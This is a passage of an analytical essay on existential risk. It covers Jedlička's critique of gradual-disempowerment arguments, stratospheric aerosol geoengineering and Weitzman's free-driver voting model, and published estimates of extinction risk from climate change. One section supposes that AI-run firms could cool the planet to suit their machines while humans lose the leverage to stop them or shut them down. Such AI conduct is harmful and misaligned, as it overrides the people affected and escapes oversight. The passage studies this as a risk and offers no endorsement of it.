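The argument so far assumes that people lose their influence without much resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises Kulveit and colleagues, along with Kasirzadeh, for making this assumption. He thinks they describe many ways in which each loss of influence causes the next, and hardly any in which people notice and push back. His examples of resistance are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were.

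Jedlička also doubts that the change would be the same everywhere. The European Union regulates employment and AI more strictly than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's companies. He expects some societies to restrict AI, others to embrace it and some to fight over it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point when people's expectations of very powerful AI change how it develops, possibly before anyone has built it.

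This is a serious objection to any claim that gradual disempowerment is the likely outcome, but a weaker one to the claim that it could happen. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt and argue that automated surveillance and policing could defeat it. The Luddites lost partly because the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them. Jedlička himself accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power, and that a gradual decline might continue for a long time before any unrest interrupted it.

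Tuvaluans have never been able to strike at an American oil refinery or vote out a Chinese official. Humans still do most of the world's work and pay most of its taxes, so those who worry about AI can still hurt the people they want to influence by striking or voting. That power would shrink as automation spread, and people would have little reason to use it while AI was still making them richer.

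## Cooling the planet without anyone's permission

Tuvalu cannot slow global warming by cutting its emissions, and no other country can stop it by cutting only its own. But one large country could probably cool the whole planet alone using stratospheric aerosol injection, which means releasing reflective particles high in the atmosphere. This is the best-studied form of solar geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the Earth by reflecting sunlight. A government trying only to protect its own people could use it to set the temperature for everyone.

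### How a thin haze cools the Earth

Volcanoes sometimes cool the planet. In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw 15 to 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The gas turned into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, which scattered some sunlight back to space. Rain washes such droplets out of the lower air within days, but it does not rain in the stratosphere, so these droplets spread around the world and stayed for a year or two. The Earth's surface cooled by about 0.5 °C, then warmed again as the droplets fell out.

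A permanent haze would need to block only about 1 per cent of incoming sunlight, according to *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015), by the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman. The Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, so a 1 per cent cut would remove 2.4 watts. Doubling carbon dioxide traps an extra 3.7 watts over the same area and eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C, so the haze would eventually cool it by about 2.4 ÷ 3.7 × 3, or 1.9 °C. Pinatubo's haze cooled it by much less because the droplets fell out before the sea had time to respond.

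The most likely way to maintain a haze is with specially designed aircraft. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) estimate that cooling the planet by 1 °C by 2050 would require between one and ten million tonnes of sulphur a year, anything from under a hundred to several hundred aircraft, and tens of billions of dollars a year. In 2020, Smith put the cost at about $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling.

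That is much cheaper than cutting emissions. At 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, avoiding 1 °C means not emitting about 2,200 billion tonnes. At $50 a tonne, that would cost $110 trillion. A century of haze at Smith's price would cost $1.8 trillion.

The haze would not remove carbon dioxide, so the sea would keep getting more acidic. The droplets also speed up the reactions in which chlorine destroys ozone. Sunlight drives evaporation, so a world that used haze to return to its old temperature would get slightly less rain than before. If a country spread haze over only one hemisphere, the tropical rain belt would shift towards the other, according to SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment*, and some tropical countries could lose much of their rain.

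Geoengineering may help some regions and harm others even when its average effect is small. *This technology could alter the entire planet* describes a modelling study that compared a geoengineered world with one that keeps warming. By 2070, the overall risk of malaria was about the same in both. But in the geoengineered world, millions fewer people were at risk in East Africa and 100 million more were at risk in West Africa.

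Stopping suddenly would be dangerous too. If a haze had been hiding 1 °C of warming and the flights ended, most of that degree would probably return within a decade or two, whereas the world now warms by about 0.2 °C a decade. UnHerd (2018) reported a study in which temperatures in many areas rose two to four times faster than historical averages after a sudden stop, too fast for many plants and animals to move in time. In 2018 Andy Parker and Peter Irvine replied that a long interruption is unlikely, because the haze would last for months and any of several countries could restart the flights in that time. But a war or collapse that disabled all of those countries at once would add rapid warming to the damage it had already done.

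### Weitzman's free driver

Weitzman calls a country a "free driver" if it can cool the planet so cheaply that it sets the level for everyone. In his model, each country has a preferred amount of cooling and suffers more the further the actual amount is from it. He assumes that cooling costs nothing, no treaty limits it, and no country can reverse another's cooling.

Suppose there are five countries of equal population. A wants no cooling, and B, C, D and E want 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 °C. If B cools the planet by 0.5 °C, it is satisfied, but C adds another half a degree, then D does, then E. At 2 °C E stops, because it has what it wants. The other four all think the planet is now too cold, but they can only add particles, which would make it colder still. The level is therefore the highest that any country wants:

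cooling = max(0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2) = 2 °C

Free riding leads Barrett's ten countries to cut emissions too little. A free driver is a country that pays almost nothing to cool the planet and ignores the harm to other countries, so it cools the planet too much. The world could have both problems at once.

Weitzman's remedy is a vote in which raising the level of geoengineering takes three-quarters of the votes and lowering it takes a quarter. He thinks that overdoing geoengineering is riskier than underdoing it, and suggests, "somewhat arbitrarily", counting each degree of excess cooling as three times as bad as each degree of shortfall. The table applies this weighting to the five countries, counting each degree of shortfall as one unit of harm.

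| Cooling | Harm from excess | Harm from shortfall | Total harm | Would vote to raise it by 0.5 °C | Would vote to lower it by 0.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 80% | – |
| 0.5 °C | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 1 °C | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 40% | 40% |
| 1.5 °C | 9 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 20% | 60% |
| 2 °C | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0% | 80% |

Voters would raise the level from 0 to 0.5 °C and then stop, because only 60 per cent want to go further and only 20 per cent want to go back. The total harm is also lowest at 0.5 °C. Weitzman proves that in his model the vote always chooses the least harmful level if the voting threshold matches the weights given to excess and shortfall. If excess is three times as harmful as shortfall, the matching threshold is 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or three-quarters. If they were equally harmful, a simple majority would choose 1 °C.

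Weitzman thinks this problem may be easier to solve than free riding, because cooling is so cheap that countries need not argue over who pays. But he admits that his proposal is almost surely naive. He suggests weighting votes by population, which would give India and China together about 35 per cent of the vote, enough to block any increase in cooling and to order a reduction against everyone else's wishes. Someone would also have to make country E obey, and states that could reliably do that would have little need to fear a free driver.

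### Would other countries allow it?

Country E gets its way in the model because the other countries do nothing in response. Real governments could punish it, warm the planet back up or pay it to stop.

Horton and colleagues think that the threat of punishment would deter almost everyone. They count only ten states with the industry to build the aircraft: the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Brazil, Canada, Britain, France and Germany. They doubt that a company or billionaire could do it alone, because aerospace firms depend on government contracts and would not build such a fleet against their government's wishes. They think only the United States and China could go ahead despite strong opposition.

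They use India as an example. If India began cooling the planet over both superpowers' objections, China could stop selling it the ingredients for its medicines and press Russia to withhold spare parts for India's armed forces. Either superpower could also attack India's computer networks. SRM360 adds that the downsides of acting alone would come quickly and fall on one country, while the benefits would be slow, uncertain and shared with the world. A country that wanted cooling would therefore probably look for partners first. Joshua Horton also wrote the SRM360 article, so the two sources are not independent.

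Horton and colleagues test their view on three disputes from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union both favoured research in Antarctica, which went ahead, and both came to oppose nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which ended. They disagreed about Project West Ford, a US military plan to scatter millions of copper needles in orbit to reflect radio signals. The Soviet Union threatened to destroy the belt of needles by sending others round in the opposite direction. American officials decided the threat was empty and launched the needles in 1963.

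These cases are less reassuring than Horton and colleagues suggest. After the superpowers agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, France continued until 1974 and China until 1980. A country that cooled the planet for eleven or seventeen years against the wishes of both superpowers would have had a large effect, and stopping suddenly would also be dangerous. In the West Ford case, the side that wanted to act went ahead. Horton and colleagues also consider only a fast cooling of about 0.5 °C a decade, which they don't think is sensible. Other countries might find a smaller or slower programme less worth fighting over.

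A country could in principle warm the planet back up by releasing a powerful greenhouse gas, such as methane or one of the HFCs. Weitzman assumes that this would be too difficult, and says that if it were easy, his model would have no definite outcome. If one country cooled the planet by 2 °C and another cancelled it, the first would cool it by another 2 °C, and both would go on spending until one couldn't afford to. A game-theory study on the London School of Economics website compares a world where countries can only cool the planet with one where they can also warm it. When countries can do both, they either enter an arms race or abstain, depending on how much their preferred temperatures differ. An arms race would be worse than a free driver, because the atmosphere would contain a lot of both haze and greenhouse gas, and the temperature could change quickly if either side stopped.

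Bargaining looks more promising. In the example, if E agreed to 0.5 °C instead of 2 °C, it would lose 1.5 units and the others would gain a total of 12, so they could pay E more than it lost and still benefit. But this also gives countries a reason to threaten cooling they don't want so that others will pay them not to do it. The Wire China (2022) reports that some security experts worry about such blackmail. A 2021 US intelligence estimate described an "increasing chance" that countries would test and deploy large-scale solar geoengineering on their own.

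The time a programme would take may restrain countries more than any of this. The aircraft it needs do not exist. Smith (2024) estimates that the planet would reach the target temperature about two decades after a government funded the programme. Other governments would see the fleet being built and have years to object, bargain or join in.

### Balloons, start-ups and bans

In 2022 a two-person American start-up called Make Sunsets began the first commercial attempt to cool the planet, launching balloons filled with sulphur dioxide in Mexico instead of waiting for aircraft. It sells "cooling credits" to people who want to offset their emissions. Its co-founder, Luke Iseman, told Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* that "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it".

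In 2023 the Mexican government announced that it intended to ban solar geoengineering, and Make Sunsets moved its launches to Nevada and California. The announcement is often mistaken for a ban. Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters* notes that the EPA wrongly said Mexico had banned the company, then corrected itself. The EPA had demanded information from Make Sunsets in April 2025. The company disclosed in reply that it had released about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide in total, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*.

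Cooling the planet by 1 °C would take at least two million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, or 20 million times as much. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reports that Make Sunsets was still launching balloons in February 2026, but by December it had 13 months of cash left.

Stardust, an Israeli-American company, is much better funded. It has raised $75 million to develop its own reflective particles and wants governments as customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). The company says it would deploy them only if governments asked, which makes it less of a free driver than Make Sunsets. But its investors will probably make money only if some government decides to cool the planet, so they have a reason to encourage one to do so. The particles also may not work. Horton and colleagues consider sulphur the only material with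 a clear path to use, and think solid particles still depend on research succeeding.

Tennessee banned the practice in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida made it a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Some supporters of these laws wrongly believe that the government already sprays chemicals from airliners. *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* (Hiar, 2026) describes a campaign called The GeoFight, which is using lawsuits and donations to turn more people against the technology. Alaska is moving away from bans and towards permits with close oversight, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026). None of these laws would protect a state from a haze released elsewhere.

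Interest among governments is growing, though mostly in private. In *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026), former UN official Cynthia Scharf says that policymakers in the United States and the European Union are considering solar geoengineering but won't yet say so publicly. In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a summit on deliberate climate intervention in Reykjavik. *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, 2026) reports that they were still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Only a few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had called for an end to public funding for geoengineering research.

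Lazard (2026) finds in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly seem to be seeking a strategic advantage while governance falls behind. Kelkar (2026) reports in *Weather sovereignty* that the American and Chinese governments have begun to treat the subject as a national security issue. If each feared that the other would act first, both would have less reason to wait for an agreement.

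No state has deployed the technology at scale. Kushnir wrote in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (3 December 2026) that the world had still not decided whether to use it. Fear of side effects and of other countries' reactions may be part of the reason, but nobody has the necessary aircraft either. We can infer little from this inaction about whether states would hold back if they had the means, so the record so far neither confirms nor refutes Weitzman's model.

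### Could an AI-run industry be a free driver?

In Critch's production web, firms ruin the air and water as a side effect of making things. The free-driver model suggests another way Earth could become uninhabitable. An AI-run firm might deliberately make the planet colder, drier or less corrosive to suit its machines, even without wanting to hurt anyone. This is only a hypothesis. It requires a firm that gains from the change, a cheap way to make it, and nobody both willing and able to prevent it.

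At today's scale, data centres would save far less from a cooler planet than they would spend on cooling it. Suppose that a fifth of the 485 terawatt-hours they used in 2025 was used to remove heat, at $80 per megawatt-hour, for a total of about $7.8 billion. If air that was 1 °C colder cut that bill by 3 per cent, all the world's data centres together would save about $230 million a year. Cooling the planet by 1 °C would cost them $18 billion. The industry would have to be nearly 80 times larger before the savings covered the cost of the haze, which would take about 28 years at last year's growth of 17 per cent. For a single firm with a tenth of the industry to break even, the industry would have to be nearly 800 times larger. The calculation leaves out any benefit to other machines and any fall in the price of cooling the planet, both of which would bring the date closer.

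Temperature is also the only one of the three conditions that anyone knows how to change cheaply. Nobody has a cheap way to dry the whole atmosphere or remove the oxygen that makes iron rust. Each extra degree of cooling costs more than the last, because when people release more sulphur, the droplets merge into bigger ones, which reflect less light per tonne and fall out of the air sooner.

If the means did become cheap, the number of actors who had them would matter a great deal. Suppose that actors' preferences are spread evenly and at random between 0 and 2 °C of cooling. With one capable actor, the expected level is 1 °C. With n actors it is

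2 × n ÷ (n + 1)

which gives 1.67 °C for five actors and 1.98 °C for a hundred. Most of the hundred could be quite moderate, and the most extreme one would still decide. In 2019 Bostrom gave a warning that fits this case. He advised researchers not to develop forms of geoengineering that would let "random individuals" drastically alter the climate on their own, and put such work in the same list as bioweapons. Sulphur from a fleet of aircraft is not such a technology. It might become one if automated factories could build the fleet for anybody who asked.

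Bostrom also sees geoengineering as a protection, suggesting that global warming could threaten civilisation only if geoengineering did not work. If an AI-run economy overheated the planet, people with a cheap way to cool it could protect themselves, but they would depend on whoever ran the flights that maintained the cooling haze. If automated firms did this, shutting them down would also bring back the warming that the haze had masked, giving people another reason to leave the firms running.

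The restraints on countries might not work on automated firms. India would probably back down because it needs medicines and spare parts from countries that would object. Firms in the production web would get their supplies from one another, and if they all did better in a colder climate, only people would object, and they would have little left to bargain with.

If the example included a sixth actor, an automated firm that wanted 10 °C of cooling and had the means to produce it, the free-driver level would rise from 2 to 10 °C. The last ice age was only about 6 °C colder than the pre-industrial climate. Under Weitzman's voting rule, with one vote for each of the six, the level would stay at 0.5 °C, because a vote counts the same however extreme the voter's preference. The rule would protect people only while they held more than a quarter of the votes and could enforce the result.

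The history of geoengineering gives no evidence that such an actor would exist. Every government that has considered cooling the planet represents people who need roughly the same temperatures and depend on the same few crops. These governments may disagree about half a degree or whose monsoon to put at risk, but none wants an ice age. Weitzman's model takes the actors' preferences as given, so it can show how one extreme preference could prevail, but not whether AI systems would have one.

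## Why climate change is rarely rated an extinction risk

People have unintentionally warmed the planet by about 1.4 °C, and current policies would take the warming to nearly 3 °C by 2100. Most researchers who have tried to estimate the chance of climate change killing everyone, or permanently ending civilisation, put it at 1 in 1,000 or less. Such low estimates are compatible with severe harm. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of the 8.2 billion people alive today would be by far the worst in history, but it would still leave 82 million survivors, about the population of Germany.

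### The estimates and how people reached them

The best-known figure comes from *The Precipice* (2020) by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over a century. The term covers both extinction and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, so his figure for extinction alone would be lower. In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he says he found no known way for warming to cause either outcome. Most of the figure allows for ways that nobody has thought of. Nuclear weapons are a precedent for this kind of unknown danger. Governments had them from 1945, but scientists realised only in the early 1980s that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. People in 1960 were reasonable to fear that nuclear war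 might end humanity, even though they could not yet say how.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's caveat that his numbers are only a guide to the right order of magnitude. *The Precipice Revisited* does not replace his 1 in 1,000 estimate with a new number, but it gives two reasons why the risk now looks lower. People are emitting much less than the worst-case path assumed, and the IPCC has become more confident that the climate is not extremely sensitive. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, there was about a 1 in 6 chance that doubling carbon dioxide would cause more than 4.5 °C of warming. The IPCC now thinks it 95 per cent likely that the warming would be below 5 °C.

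*Climate change and longtermism* (Halstead, 2022) gives a much lower estimate. John Halstead did the research for a book by the philosopher William MacAskill. He built several models of extinction from the direct effects of warming and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time. He also modelled an indirect route, in which damage to farming causes civil conflict that draws major powers into war. His best guess for the risk of an existential catastrophe by that route is also about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000. He warns that many of the inputs have almost no research behind them. Nineteen experts vetted the work, according to *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*.

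A reader of the same summary objects that nobody can be so sure about runaway warming. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Halstead has misunderstood the physics, and a 1 in 10 chance of extinction if he has, that alone gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, ten times his figure for direct effects. Ord and Halstead agree about most of the science, and their estimates differ largely because they make different allowances for being wrong.

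In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, about half of them experts and half "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, lists the superforecasters' figures for AI (0.38 per cent), nuclear war (0.074), pathogens (0.012) and natural disasters (0.0043), but none for climate change. These add up to about 0.47 per cent, but we can't attribute the rest of the 1 per cent to climate change, because medians from separate questions need not add up to the median for the total.

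Good Judgment (2022), a forecasting company, put the question to superforecasters and did not require them to agree. Urtubey (2022) reports in *Superforecasting longterm risks* that they did not forecast human extinction by 2100 or 2300, although they thought warming could kill billions. They gave this answer even though, according to *Superforecasting long term risks and climate change*, they were pessimistic that politicians or the public would make hard choices.

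| Estimate | What it covers | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Extinction or permanent collapse within a century | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Halstead, 2022, direct effects | Extinction, over all time | About 1 in 100,000 at most |
| Halstead, 2022, indirect effects | Existential catastrophe, mainly through war | About 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 1,000 at most |
| 80,000 Hours | What climate change adds to other existential risks | About 1 in 1,000 at most |
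| Good Judgment's superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 or 2300 | Not expected |

The careers charity 80,000 Hours gives its figure in its *Climate change problem profile*. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reviews the debate but gives no figure of his own.

Nobody has a track record at this kind of forecast. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed the views of either the experts or the superforecasters in the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were equally accurate on the 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which gives little reason to trust one group over the other about 2100.

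### What the IPCC does and does not assess

The IPCC does not estimate the probability of human extinction. It reviews published research on how the climate is changing, how this affects people and nature, and how to cut emissions. It assesses dangerous possibilities such as the collapse of ice sheets, and rates the risk at each level of warming in five areas, including extreme weather and abrupt, irreversible change.

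Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies, thinks IPCC reports cover high temperatures too little. His *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (2023) cites a count showing that under 10 per cent of the temperature rises mentioned in the reports are 3 °C or more. Yet over 60 per cent of respondents to a survey of IPCC authors expected at least that much warming by 2100. In 2014, the IPCC noted that few researchers had quantified the global effects of warming above 3 °C. The IPCC has not investigated extinction and ruled it out, nor has it said that warming will end humanity, so it is a mistake to cite it for either claim.

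### Heat and hunger

Warming can kill most directly by overheating the body. People at rest produce about 100 watts of heat, which they have to lose through the skin. In hot weather they do this mostly by sweating, but sweat evaporates slowly in humid air. Scientists therefore measure the danger by wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. It reaches 35 °C, for example, when the air is at 40 °C with about 70 per cent humidity. Sweating then cannot cool the skin below 35 °C, and even a healthy person resting in the shade would probably die within about six hours.

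Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber proposed this limit in 2010. They calculated that some regions would begin to exceed it after about 7 °C of global warming, and that most places where people now live would exceed it at times after 11 to 12 °C.

Later experiments found that the body starts to overheat below that limit. Daniel Vecellio and colleagues (2022) had 24 healthy young adults swallow temperature sensors and do light exercise in a hot chamber. The researchers slowly raised the heat or humidity until the volunteers' body temperature began to climb steadily. This happened at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31 °C in humid air and 25 to 28 °C in very hot, dry air. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier limit, because the volunteers were moving and the experiment stopped long before anyone was in danger of dying. But older people cope less well with heat than these volunteers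 did.

The highest wet-bulb temperatures in the tropics rise by roughly a degree for each degree of warming there. A limit 4 °C lower would therefore lower Sherwood and Huber's thresholds by about as much, to 3 °C of warming for some regions and 7 or 8 °C for most places where people live. This makes the danger to outdoor workers in South Asia or the Persian Gulf much more immediate.

Climate change does not make the whole Earth unliveable. Air conditioning works at these temperatures as long as the power stays on, and many places would remain cool enough without it. Ord found that in models with up to 20 °C of warming, substantial areas stayed habitable, especially coasts and high plateaus such as Tibet. He compares the result to a planet with a third of Earth's land, which would still be large enough for a civilisation. People already live with average temperatures of about 10 °C in Britain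 and 25 °C in South Asia.

Crop failure would probably kill more people than heat. Halstead reports projections in which the average person eats more than today even after 4 °C of warming, because farming improves faster than the climate harms it. Poor countries could still have famines despite the higher average, and there is less research on warming above 4.4 °C. Catherine Richards and colleagues (2023) made one of the bleakest estimates, that 8 to 12 °C of warming by 2100 would starve about six billion people. A commenter on *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming* objects that this estimate holds the area of cropland constant, although farmers would move towards the poles. Northern soils are often poor, so moving would replace only part of the loss. But the UN expects about ten billion people in 2100, so about four billion would survive even under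 this estimate.

### What stops the warming

Fossil fuel is finite. Some researchers have assumed that 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes of carbon remain in the ground, mostly as coal, but Halstead points out that much of it is too deep or scattered to extract. Estimates of what people could recover run from 1 to 3 trillion tonnes. Burning 3 trillion tonnes of carbon produces 11 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that would add 5 °C to the 1.4 °C so far:

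11,000 × 0.45 ÷ 1,000 + 1.4 = 6.4 °C

Halstead similarly estimates that the most likely warming is 7 °C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5 °C. At today's rate of emissions, burning that much fuel would take almost 300 years. Solar power is now cheaper than coal in most markets, so it seems unlikely that anyone would mine the last and most expensive seams.

People do not control all the carbon, however. Frozen ground in the Arctic and methane trapped in ice on the sea floor each hold far more carbon than people have emitted so far. Scientists expect most of it to stay where it is or leak out over many centuries. Ord accepts this but says he could not find a firm upper limit.

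The other brake is that a warmer planet radiates more heat to space. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so each degree of warming sends out roughly 3 extra watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide traps 3.7 watts, and about 1.2 °C of warming would restore the balance if nothing else changed. But warm air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. These feedbacks cancel part of the extra outgoing heat. If they cancel a fraction f, then

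warming from a doubling = 1.2 ÷ (1 − f)

The IPCC's best estimate of 3 °C corresponds to f = 0.6, and 5 °C to f = 0.76. Warming grows without limit as f approaches 1.

A runaway greenhouse would boil the oceans, as probably happened on Venus if it ever had any. It would require air so humid that heat could escape only from the upper layers, which stay at about the same temperature however hot the ground gets. The Earth could then radiate no more than about 280 watts per square metre, and would keep heating if it absorbed more than that. It now absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, so it would need to absorb about a sixth more. Adding carbon dioxide does not increase the sunlight reaching the Earth, though losing clouds and ice would let the Earth absorb more of it.

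According to Halstead, models suggest that a runaway greenhouse effect would take at least 3,000 ppm of carbon dioxide. Burning 3 trillion tonnes of carbon would raise the concentration to only about 1,840 ppm, even if all of it stayed in the air. Kemp, who is much more worried than Halstead, reports that in 2009 the IPCC considered a Venus-like outcome virtually impossible. Ord is less comfortable about a milder version called a moist greenhouse, which might add 40 °C. Scientists think it is very unlikely, but it occurs in some models.

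A smaller jump in temperature is easier to imagine. In a 2019 model by Tapio Schneider and colleagues, the low clouds that shade the subtropical oceans broke up once carbon dioxide passed about 1,200 ppm, which warmed the planet by a further 8 °C. Halstead thinks this warming, added to the roughly 5 °C that people would already have caused, could plausibly kill hundreds of millions. At today's rate of increase, carbon dioxide would take about three centuries to reach 1,200 ppm.

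### What ancient hot periods can show

According to Halstead, the Earth has been more than 17 °C warmer than now several times without feedbacks wiping out all life. He adds that hot periods in the last 145 million years did not bring ecological disaster. About 56 million years ago, for example, the planet warmed by 5 or 6 °C over several thousand years. Many species on the deep-sea floor died out, but mammals spread.

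Ord hoped this record would settle the matter but found it less reassuring than he had expected. Some of the hot periods came when the continents formed a single landmass, which changes how the air and sea carry heat. Measurements of ancient temperatures are often thousands of years apart, so they could miss a short spike. People may also be warming the planet faster than it has ever warmed.

Kemp reads the geological record more pessimistically. He notes that warming probably played a part in all five mass extinctions, including the worst, about 250 million years ago, and that the planet is now warming around ten times as fast as it did then. He cites a 2021 analysis in which about 5.2 °C of warming was enough to make a mass extinction likely.

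The two men are partly answering different questions. Past hot periods are good evidence that burning fossil fuels won't kill all life on Earth, but the animals that survived them did not depend on farming or electricity. Humans could also survive a mass extinction of other species, because they can grow their own food and cool their houses. But no human species, including ours, has lived through the 6 °C or more of warming that burning most of the recoverable fossil fuel might cause.

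### The Climate Endgame debate

In 2022 Kemp and ten colleagues published *Climate Endgame*, which argued that researchers had dangerously neglected the worst outcomes of climate change, including human extinction. They proposed studying how warming could kill very large numbers of people, which societies would break down, and how climate change would combine with other disasters.

Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied in the same journal that scientists had, if anything, studied extremes too much, since thousands of papers used a very high emissions scenario that the growth of clean energy had made implausible. Kemp accepts that this scenario is now less likely, but answers that lower emissions could still produce high temperatures if the climate is sensitive. He cites Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman's calculation that 700 ppm of carbon dioxide would create about a 10 per cent chance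 of warming above 6 °C, though the IPCC's newer range for climate sensitivity makes that chance slightly lower. Both sides are partly right, because many researchers have modelled crops or rainfall under very high emissions, but hardly any have traced how a bad harvest could bring down a government and then lead to war.

Kemp also accuses Ord of answering an easier question than the one he set himself. Ord concludes that warming wouldn't make the whole Earth uninhabitable, but war, disease and hunger could kill everyone while the planet was still habitable. Kemp imagines a world in 2075 that has warmed by 4 °C. After a hurricane hits New York, NATO starts spraying reflective particles from aircraft to cool the planet, which worsens international tensions until a nuclear war breaks out. The war stops the flights, so temperatures shoot up soon after the nuclear winter. Meanwhile, a modified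 smallpox virus spreads from an abandoned laboratory, and the last human dies near Dunedin, New Zealand.

He presents this as speculation, and its probability depends on how likely each disaster is to cause the next. If a chain has five steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the same as Halstead's best guess. If each step has a 1 in 3 chance, the chance is 1 in 243, and nobody has data that could settle which figure is closer.

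Kemp notes that droughts and small shifts in climate seem to have helped bring down dozens of states and empires. The Maya city of Caracol came through one drought almost unharmed, but a similar one coincided with its collapse, when it was already suffering from war and inequality. Halstead replies that climate has so far been a much weaker cause of civil war than poverty or weak government. He finds it hard to see how climate change could push the United States into war with China or Russia, though he thinks a war between India and Pakistan is more plausible.

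Ord doubts that combined disasters add much risk. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from a natural pandemic at 1 in 10,000. If there were a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming, and such warming made that catastrophe ten times as likely, the combination would add only about 1 in 22,000. The same calculation gives a larger result when the other risk is large. Ord puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10, and if the strain of climate change raised it by a tenth, that would add 1 in 100. He guesses that climate change adds between 0.1 and 1 per cent to total existential risk by making other problems harder to handle. That is at least as much as his figure for climate change itself, so on this point he is closer to Kemp than their dispute suggests.

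### Bostrom's "worse global warming"

Bostrom asks what would have to change before many small emissions could together devastate civilisation. In that scenario, no single person or government could cause the disaster alone, and none would want it.

His main change is to make the climate several times more sensitive, so that the same emissions cause 15 or 20 °C of warming instead of 3. He also imagines that fossil fuels are more plentiful and cheaper to extract, and that clean energy is more expensive and harder to develop. In his scenario, carbon dioxide might build up for years with little visible effect before temperatures suddenly rose sharply. He adds that solar geoengineering might have to be impossible.

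Bostrom admits that a climate so sensitive to carbon dioxide is far-fetched, because the gas was about ten times as concentrated 500 million years ago, and complex life would probably not have evolved in such a climate. He suggests a more realistic variation in which the danger comes from artificial chemicals, such as CFCs. If industry had needed them in far greater amounts, and their effect on the climate had been large and delayed, the world could have been in serious trouble before anyone noticed.

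Bostrom imagines an act that would save almost anyone a fraction of their yearly income but would devastate civilisation if half the world did it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt that many people, which is less than $400 for someone who earns $40,000 a year. Appeals to conscience would help only a little. If people became twice as altruistic and resisted savings of up to 2 per cent, they would avoid disaster only in cases where the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent.

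Bostrom's evidence is that most people give very little to charities that work abroad, though he concedes that people might sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good. A survey of almost 130,000 people in 125 countries gives some support for a more hopeful view. In it, 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight global warming (Andre et al., 2024). If they meant it, fewer than half would take Bostrom's bargain. But their answers did not commit them to paying, and respondents guessed that only 43 per cent of their compatriots would agree to give. People who expect others to take the bargain may see little point in refusing it themselves.

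Cheap solar power got round this problem by lowering X, but in Bostrom's imaginary world that escape doesn't exist.

### Which limits would hold for other producers

Climate change is the best example of people unintentionally making the Earth less habitable, but estimates put the likely result far short of extinction. Even burning all recoverable fossil fuel would probably leave large areas habitable. Anyone who argues that competing AI firms would accidentally kill everyone therefore has to explain how the damage would reach people in Tibet and on cool coasts, and why they could not adapt to it.

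But some of what protects people from carbon dioxide would not protect them from other kinds of damage. The supply of fossil fuel is limited, and each extra tonne of carbon dioxide traps a little less heat than the last. A poisonous chemical made from common materials might have neither limit. A warmer Earth also radiates more heat to space, which slows warming from any cause but does nothing about poisoned air or lost farmland.

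If warming ruined the world economy, emissions would also fall, because people would drive less, make less steel and burn less coal. Factories that ran without people would not slow down for this reason. Adaptation also depends on who controls land and electricity. Families can move north or buy air conditioners today, but an automated firm might outbid them for the land and the power.

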